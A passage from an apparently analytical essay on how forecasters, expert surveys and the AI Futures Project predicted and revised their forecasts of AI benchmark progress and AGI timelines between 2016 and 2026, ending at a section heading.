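Forecasters did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored predictions that Steinhardt had published in July 2022. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters gave. Steinhardt had correctly listed most sources of improvement on MATH, but he forgot that larger models would also have more training data, which was Hoffmann's main point.

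### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested a broader group of 169 people. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, so called because they had predicted other events unusually well. They exchanged arguments for months, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's mind much.

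In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's organisers scored the first 38 of its 172 questions. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
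| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the specialists, only the Olympiad result was a serious surprise, since events with a 20% or 40% chance are common. The superforecasters had given three of the results less than a 10% chance. Multiplying the four probabilities together would overstate how wrong both groups were, because the questions weren't independent. The same few language models improved on all of them, so the four results in the table are closer to one or two surprises than four.

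The tournament's forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology, which also counts against the idea that forecasters are simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted.

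Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a program that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the program either. Some of the program's success came from questions about quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted Minerva.

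### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

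A reader commented on the article that the hard set held only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. On a set this small, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. Four years of expected progress amounted to about three extra problems, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears from the percentages.

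In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked what METR's time horizon at 80% success, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

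Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December is 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, the same pace that Kwa and colleagues had measured for 2019 to 2025. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, which would require the doubling time to lengthen to more than two years after 2026. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, but taken at face value, these two imply that growth would soon slow sharply.

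In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the panel, scored a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about speed, as events they expected in six months took between six and eighteen. Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel but still underestimated progress in mathematics. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon looked on course.

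### Forecasts that were accurate or too fast

Not all forecasters were slow. A survey by the AI Digest, open from November 2024 to January 2025, asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
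| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most respondents were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later predicted the benchmarks just as well. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, which helped respondents who answered after the announcement. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, more than half of the gain for the whole period.

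The best-known successful forecast from before ChatGPT is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story published in August 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI. It imagines the next five years one at a time. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots in wide use, training runs costing over $100 million, models that reason step by step and American controls on the export of AI chips. He expected AI to play the board game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero already played it well in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has not happened on anything like the scale he described. The story gave no probabilities for these events, so nobody can score it as strictly as an entry in Steinhardt's contest. It is also famous because its predictions did well, and few people read the stories from 2021 that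 failed.

Forecasts about physical products and professions often erred in the other direction, predicting change too early. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service by 2021, and in 2022 it closed the company it had funded to develop the technology. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. These people were predicting reliable deployment, often of something they were selling, so their errors are compatible with other forecasters having underestimated progress on benchmarks.

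### Why forecasters were slow

Psychologists can explain this by people's tendency to misjudge exponential growth. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to estimate intuitively what it would be five years later. The index grew by a factor of about 2.7 each year, so continuing the pattern gives roughly 22,000. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half of that.

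Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that showing people more of the series didn't help. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes participants as using a constant growth rate that was much too low, with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. Someone using exactly a fifth would expect the index to grow by 22% a year and reach only about 400. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people did considerably better with decreasing series.

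This bias may explain why the public on the LEAP panel forecast an eight-hour time horizon for 2037, but it doesn't explain the skilled forecasters' errors. Scores with a ceiling follow an S-curve, so a fair test is whether people expected steady growth in the *odds* of a correct answer (the share right divided by the share wrong). Hypermind's forecasts for MATH were about 13%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the four years. From a starting score of 6.9%, these imply exponential growth, with the odds roughly doubling every year. The actual odds rose fourteenfold in the first year. Likewise, the LEAP experts' forecast for 2026 fits a time horizon that doubles every seven months. Both groups expected exponential growth but set the rate too low.

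Todd admits that his earlier forecasts had a version of this bias. He hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025.

Anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a number one has just seen, may also explain the low forecasts. A participant in Steinhardt's contest suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores had pulled less informed forecasters' estimates down. The AI Digest survey allows a rough test of anchoring on AI companies' revenue, which measures adoption rather than capability. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, based partly on August 2024 data, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates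 that the highest growth rate respondents commonly used, threefold a year, would have given $19.2 billion from the correct starting point. The old starting figure therefore explains less than a quarter of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

There is better evidence that forecasters reacted too little to news. In July 2022 Steinhardt noted that combining the methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla, both already public, should give about 74.2% on MMLU. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, lower than his estimate even though it covered almost another year of research. In the persuasion tournament's first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they had missed Minerva, which had just scored 50.3%.

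Forecasting became harder in 2025 because capability progress had sped up the year before and nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the forecast will be wrong whichever trend holds, and a forecaster who does this on ten benchmarks will be wrong in the same direction on all ten. *Hurtling through 2026*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, records a January 2026 forecast of the 50% time horizon that already looked too conservative by early March.

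In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described his own under-reaction to AI risk. He had long accepted in theory that very capable AI might arrive within decades, but seeing recent systems worried him more than the arguments had. He argued that people who can foresee being alarmed by such systems should be more alarmed already, because a rational forecaster can't expect their probability to rise on average. For example, someone who gives an event a 5% chance can think it at most 10% likely that they will ever raise that estimate to 50%. If they expect a model next year that would raise it to 50%, their 5% is too low.

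Carlsmith was writing about danger, but the argument applies equally to the pace of progress. Forecasters can use it as a check before any result is known.

### Which benchmarks people remember

All of this evidence over-represents tests on which models improved quickly. People still discuss MATH and MMLU, but seldom Steinhardt's test of altered images, where progress fell short of the forecast. His report on the second year covers only MATH and MMLU. Even if forecasters overestimated progress as often as they underestimated it, readers who heard only about the fastest-improving benchmarks would see mostly underestimates. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found weak evidence that users had overestimated progress.

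A fairer count uses only sets of questions fixed in advance. Models beat the median forecast on three of Steinhardt's four benchmarks in 2022, on all four AI questions that the persuasion tournament's organisers highlighted, and on four of five in the AI Digest survey, two of them only barely. That makes 11 of 13, but four of the 13 questions used MATH or MMLU, and most of the results came from the same models. Organisers also tend to choose tests that AI companies already compete on. Some AI Digest respondents expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified because companies employ people to raise their scores on it.

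## 2016 to 2026: how forecast dates moved

Anyone can check a benchmark forecast within a year or two, but most forecasts of when AI will match people at every kind of work are for dates still in the future. The best evidence about those forecasts is how forecasters have revised them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which has asked published machine learning researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another is about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

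| Fielded | Responses | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In a fourth survey, fielded in December 2024, the HLMI date moved to about 2042.

The forecast date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Those releases gave researchers new information, but they could have learned much of it from GPT-3 two years before the 2022 survey. Researchers seem to have reacted late and then corrected their forecasts.

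The two questions should have nearly the same answer, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 results, puts full automation 69 years after HLMI. The survey asks about full automation only after respondents have considered particular occupations, including one they expect to be among the last to be automated, and this probably makes them think of the hardest cases. The way the answers are combined also partly explains the very late dates. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves, so a date a century away depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

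The survey's forecast dates also depend on how it asks for a probability. Some respondents name the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, and others give the chance that it will exist within a set number of years. The second group's answers imply later dates. Someone might name 2045 as the 50% year but, when asked about the next 20 years, say 20%, because a small number feels safer for a dramatic event. A forecaster with a settled view would give matching answers to both questions. AI Impacts combines the two groups, so its headline date is a compromise between them.

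The people surveyed have also changed. Like the 2016 survey, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* sampled researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had nearly four times as many respondents, from a wider set of publications. Most groups of researchers responded to it at similar rates, which is reassuring, but about 85% of those invited did not respond, and nobody knows whether they expect HLMI later than those who did. A 2019 follow-up by another team defined HLMI differently, so its results do not fill the gap between the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

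AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026, 21 months after researchers had answered it. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for results newer than those from 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Over 21 months, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows eightfold, and one that doubles every four months grows 38-fold. The respondents had seen the first reasoning models but not the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

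### One team's dates, 2018 to January 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small team that publishes the reasons for its forecasts, so readers can see why its dates moved, which they can't learn from surveys. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2024. He works with Eli Lifland, who ranks first among the forecasters in RAND's forecasting initiative, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

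In April 2025 the team published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. The team's later forecasts cover several milestones, which readers often confuse with one another.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match an AI company's best programmer, but 30 times faster and in 30 copies for each programmer employed |
| Automated coder | Replace all of a company's programmers: the company would rather lay them off than stop using AI for coding |
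| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research, including choosing experiments as well as the best human researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as the best human experts |

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two men's median dates for TED-AI, which the team uses as its definition of AGI.

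| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. The team worked out the 2070 date from Kokotajlo's statement that human-level AI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. His November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which is not the same event as AGI.

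In July 2022, Lifland brought his forecast date ten years closer because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved it to 2038, though GPT-4 probably contributed. In mid-2024 he moved it to 2035, at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In 2021 he had discounted such people's views because he thought AI safety attracts those who already believe AGI is near. Their opinions may have been good evidence, but he does not identify what he learned from them.

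Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median for more than two years, then moved to 2028 in February 2025. He mainly cited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that systems that do well on research benchmarks would still have several gaps to close before they could do the research itself. He said he probably found this convincing because of events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In July 2025, Lifland also moved his forecast to a later date, after correcting errors in the team's model and after a study found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

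### The December 2025 model

In December 2025 the team published a new model. With Lifland's median settings it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the closest version of the old model had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks the difference down:

- About two years came from a smaller effect of AI on AI research before the milestone.
- About one year came from slower assumed growth in computing and staff.
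- About one year came from counting the computing that experiments need, which the old model had left out.
- About one year came from other changed settings, including 0.6 years because time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected.

The largest of these corrected the old model's assumption that if AI permanently doubled the rate of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. That assumption was wrong because further improvements become harder to find. An error in the model also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone.

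The team therefore changed its date mainly because it reconsidered evidence it already had. Only about 0.6 years of the five-year revision in December came from slower measured progress, so readers who took it as news that AI had slowed were mostly wrong. By contrast, new data alone moves the date in the researcher Tom Davidson's earlier model. The model predicted AGI in 2040, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated with the faster growth in computing and algorithms that has since occurred.

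Many did take it that way. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described a delay of about three years, from 2027 to the 2030s. But 2027 was the team's *most likely* year for the milestone, and the new date was a median. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029 has 2027 as the most likely year but a median in 2029. Several papers attributed the dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo, but the site used Lifland's settings at the time. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved later by two and a half years since April 2025, and Lifland's by three and a half.

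Other people's forecasts moved the same way. Wiblin (2026), introducing a podcast episode on the subject, recalls that short timelines became popular in the AI world in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and that later that year opinion moved back toward longer timelines by more than it had shortened. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that many people had moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

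Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. In his view, progress had been faster since 2024 probably because companies were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning made up most of the total training compute, they could no longer expand it faster than that total.

### Earlier dates in 2026

That slowdown hadn't come by April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033.

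The update gives two main reasons. First, after seeing METR's revised task suite and new results, including those for Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Second, Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

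A simple extrapolation shows how much each reason matters. If the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 5.5 months, it reaches three working years in October 2031. Lowering the requirement to one year brings that date forward by about nine months, and shortening the doubling time to four months brings it forward another sixteen, to September 2029. More than a third of the change therefore comes from the lower requirement, which is based on Kokotajlo's impression of one system, and the rest is based on measurements. His own date is earlier than September 2029 because his model allows the doublings to speed up.

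Dependence on the time horizon worried the team, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. In its August update, the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the team prefers, extrapolates how much faster AI makes the company's programmers. If they now work *u* times as fast as they would without AI, the simple version assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. The time until the speed-up reaches *U* is then

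d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The next table starts from August 2026 and varies today's speed-up and the doubling time.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Months until a speed-up of 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
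| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | April 2030 |

The lower speed-ups come from a METR study that METR thinks underestimated the effect, since programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The faster doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate of their own speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Staff may well exaggerate, but a constant exaggeration would affect the size of their estimates much more than how fast the estimates grew.

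All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose most of the settings by judgement and acknowledge that their existing views may have unconsciously influenced them. Lifland also saw the results of the simple version before choosing his settings for the full one.

Overall, the August dates were only slightly earlier than those of April. But from August on, the team assumed in its forecasts that AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Only some members had assumed this before, so the change may explain part of any difference from earlier dates.

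The largest revision came in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR had just reported after an 11-week investigation that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before. The team calculated that the part of this acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the team's new forecasts in his newsletter, thezvi. Every member now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland's previous median for that milestone had been about 2030. Members put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. By Mowshowitz's account, Kokotajlo had given acceleration like this only about a 4% chance.

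### Why other groups moved the other way

Forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates later between August 2025 and July 2026. By late July, their median was October 2032 for the site's "first general AI system" and August 2028 for its easier "weakly general AI". The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier over the same period. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's date for AGI was about half a year earlier than in August 2025.

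Part of the reason is the questions' criteria. To count as Metaculus's first general AI system, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, answer questions across many subjects, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. A year of rapid progress in coding brings an automated coder much closer but does little to help a system assemble the car. Also, if a forecast date moves back eleven months over eleven months, the event is still forecast to be just as far away as before. A forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year will move their median date back by a month every month, even without bad news.

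Definitions explain less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel. In the survey that closed in May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Experts were therefore giving AGI only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so their unconditional median must be later.

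TED-AI is very similar. It also leaves out physical work, and its standard is higher than the 90th percentile, though it applies to virtually all tasks rather than all occupations. Lifland's median for it that spring was still about 17 years before the LEAP experts' conditional date. The requirement that panellists agree could explain a few of those years. Most of the disagreement must be about how fast AI will improve, especially whether AI systems will speed up the research that produces their successors. The AI Futures Project includes that effect in its model, so evidence of faster research moves its dates a long way. The same evidence should matter much less to someone who expects the effect to be small or to run into other limits.

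### News, drift and over-reaction

Lifland's forecasts before 2025 moved steadily in one direction, which might suggest that he could have predicted his own revisions. On a rough reading of his figures, the probability he gave to AGI by 2036 rose from a little over 10% in 2021 to about 20% in July 2022 and slightly more than 50% by mid-2024, when his median was 2035. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%. This suggests that his 2021 probability was too low, but is far from proving it. He was also right that he had misjudged MATH and MMLU, so at least one of his revisions responded to new evidence.

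Kokotajlo's recent record looks more erratic. In less than two years, his median went from 2027 to December 2030 and then most of the way back. It looks less erratic when the movement is compared with his initial uncertainty. A median of 2027 implies a probability of roughly 55% for AGI before 2028. At the end of 2025 he gave AGI a 9% chance by the end of 2026 and 50% by December 2030, which interpolates linearly to 19% before 2028. The middle of the team's range for November 2026 is 50%. The squared changes in probability add up to about 0.23, and the eventual outcome will add 0.25. The total of about 0.48 will be roughly twice his initial uncertainty of 0.25, which is the total a rational forecaster would expect on average. It is still far below the 2.69 that would be good evidence against him. The event also changed slightly, because the last forecast added the assumption that nobody deliberately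 slows AI down.

At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo said that he had private information pushing him towards earlier dates. He planned to revisit his forecast in one to three months and expected to move it earlier, but he kept his median where it was. That is harder to defend, because a rational forecaster would have moved it at once. His next revision was earlier, as he had expected. He was also trusting the model over his own feeling that an automated coder was less than five years away. Deferring to a careful model is reasonable, but his feeling was closer to what he believed four months later.

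The large revision in November could be justified if this acceleration really had only a 4% chance of happening. Suppose Kokotajlo had given TED-AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028, and would raise that to 50% if he saw the acceleration. His forecasts are consistent if he would otherwise lower it to 18.75%, since 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 18.75% = 20%. The 4% chance of a 30-point rise balances the 96% chance of a 1.25-point fall. Whether the revision was an over-reaction therefore depends on whether 4% was a sensible estimate.

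Mowshowitz thinks people should have seen the acceleration coming. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), he points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing faster research for months. On this view, forecasters reacted too little for most of 2026 and then made several months' revisions at once. He also worries that some people now go too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

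His caution about 2027 seems right, because doubling the pace is not enough to move a milestone from 2030 to 2027. From November 2026 to the middle of 2030 is about 3.6 years. At twice the pace, the same progress would take 1.8 years and end in the late summer of 2028. At three times the old pace, the top of METR's range, the milestone would arrive in January 2028, and at 1.3 times, the bottom of the range, in August 2029. Lifland's earlier date presumably included some acceleration already, so the date should move less than these figures suggest. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 therefore requires the pace to keep rising, and METR's measurement of the past year cannot establish that it will.

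Naam provides some evidence against it. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His data come from a different company and a shorter period than METR's, so both findings could be correct. But a forecast that moves three years mainly because of one report about one company should also allow for Naam's finding.

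Lifland's forecasts show how quickly such verdicts can change. In April 2025 his model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate and was glad he had made the adjustment. Three months later he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027, earlier than his model's date for the coder.

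## 2024 to mid-2026: reports of a slowdown and what the measurements showed

In 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his forecast back, partly because of the slowdown in pretraining that journalists had reported in November 2024. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some of the company's researchers doubted that it was reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also gaining less than they had hoped from larger models. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS conference that December, he predicted that pretraining would end in its current form, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from.

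### What the reports got right

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The table gives Ho and colleagues' estimated scores on the original scale of the index that became the ECI. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 1.81 |
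| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 2.09 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.65 |

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. In Ho and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute adds *k* × ln 10 to the score, or 0.39 if *k* is 0.17. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 higher than GPT-4, roughly the gain expected from its extra compute. But this leaves only 0.10 for nearly two years of better algorithms, which add about 0.30 a year by Ho and colleagues' central estimate. Even with the lowest of their three values for *k*, only 0.21 is left.

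Some of the disappointment came from comparing unequal increases in compute. GPT-4 had used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the same formula predicts a gain of 0.72 for an increase of that size. Orion could therefore seem a much smaller advance even if extra compute was as useful as before.

### A second way to use compute

By the time of these reports, OpenAI already had another way to use compute to make models more capable. In September 2024 it had released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train such a model by giving it many problems whose answers a program can check, and using reinforcement learning to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model also uses more compute for each answer, because it writes out a long chain of reasoning in which it can try several approaches and correct its mistakes.

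OpenAI tested both uses of compute on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, solved 12% of the problems on average. The full o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Its accuracy rose steadily with each multiplication of the compute used for either reinforcement learning or answering. Even o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, scored 2.16 on Ho and colleagues' scale, higher than GPT-4.5 did five months later.

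Sutskever had mentioned this use of compute in his December talk as one of the things that might come after pretraining. He predicted only that pretraining would end, but many people took this as a prediction about AI progress as a whole.

Developers also went on to train larger models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and charged about five times as much for it as for its previous best model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd infers from this price that the model was about five times larger. If he is right, a large increase in size could still produce a large advance 17 months after the first reports of a plateau.

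### GPT-5's reception

The slowdown debate returned when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had compared using it to talking to an expert with a PhD. Many users found it only a little better than the models they already had, and some found it colder than GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed but soon restored for paying customers. For part of the first day, GPT-5 also gave worse answers than it should have because of a fault in the system that chose between a quick model and a reasoning model. Critics took the launch as confirmation that progress had stalled.

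GPT-5 scored only 0.14 higher than o3 because o3 had come out less than four months earlier. Ho and colleagues estimated an average pace of 0.55 a year, and at that pace the expected gain over that time was 0.17. The gain over GPT-4, released 29 months before GPT-5, was 1.05, but 87% of it had already reached the public with o3. People who expected one release to bring as large a jump as GPT-4 had were judging the whole period by its last four months.

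GPT-5 also gave little information about whether larger pretraining runs still produced better models. Epoch AI estimated that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training.

### METR's doubling times

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) had already suggested that time horizons might have been growing faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using an enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon, with intervals where METR published them.

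| Models included | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both suites, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods, which is consistent with an acceleration. The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed between the suites, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three oldest models.

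However, the new suite also made progress across the same models look faster. On the old tasks, the measured horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling every 172 days. On the new tasks, it grew from 3.5 minutes to 320, doubling every 151 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, so people arguing about the model in August 2025 had a much lower figure than METR's later one.

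A single model's measured time horizon is weak evidence about the pace of progress. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 progressed through horizons of one to four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. In the new suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap heavily, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly better.

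It takes roughly ten months to distinguish a horizon that doubles every 3.5 months from one that doubles every seven. Suppose each model's measured horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent. The growth between two models is then uncertain by about 1.4 doublings, and the two rates take ten months to differ by that much. METR's chart can therefore show whether progress was faster in 2025 than in 2022, but not whether it slowed last quarter.

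### The correction of March 2026 and the top of the scale

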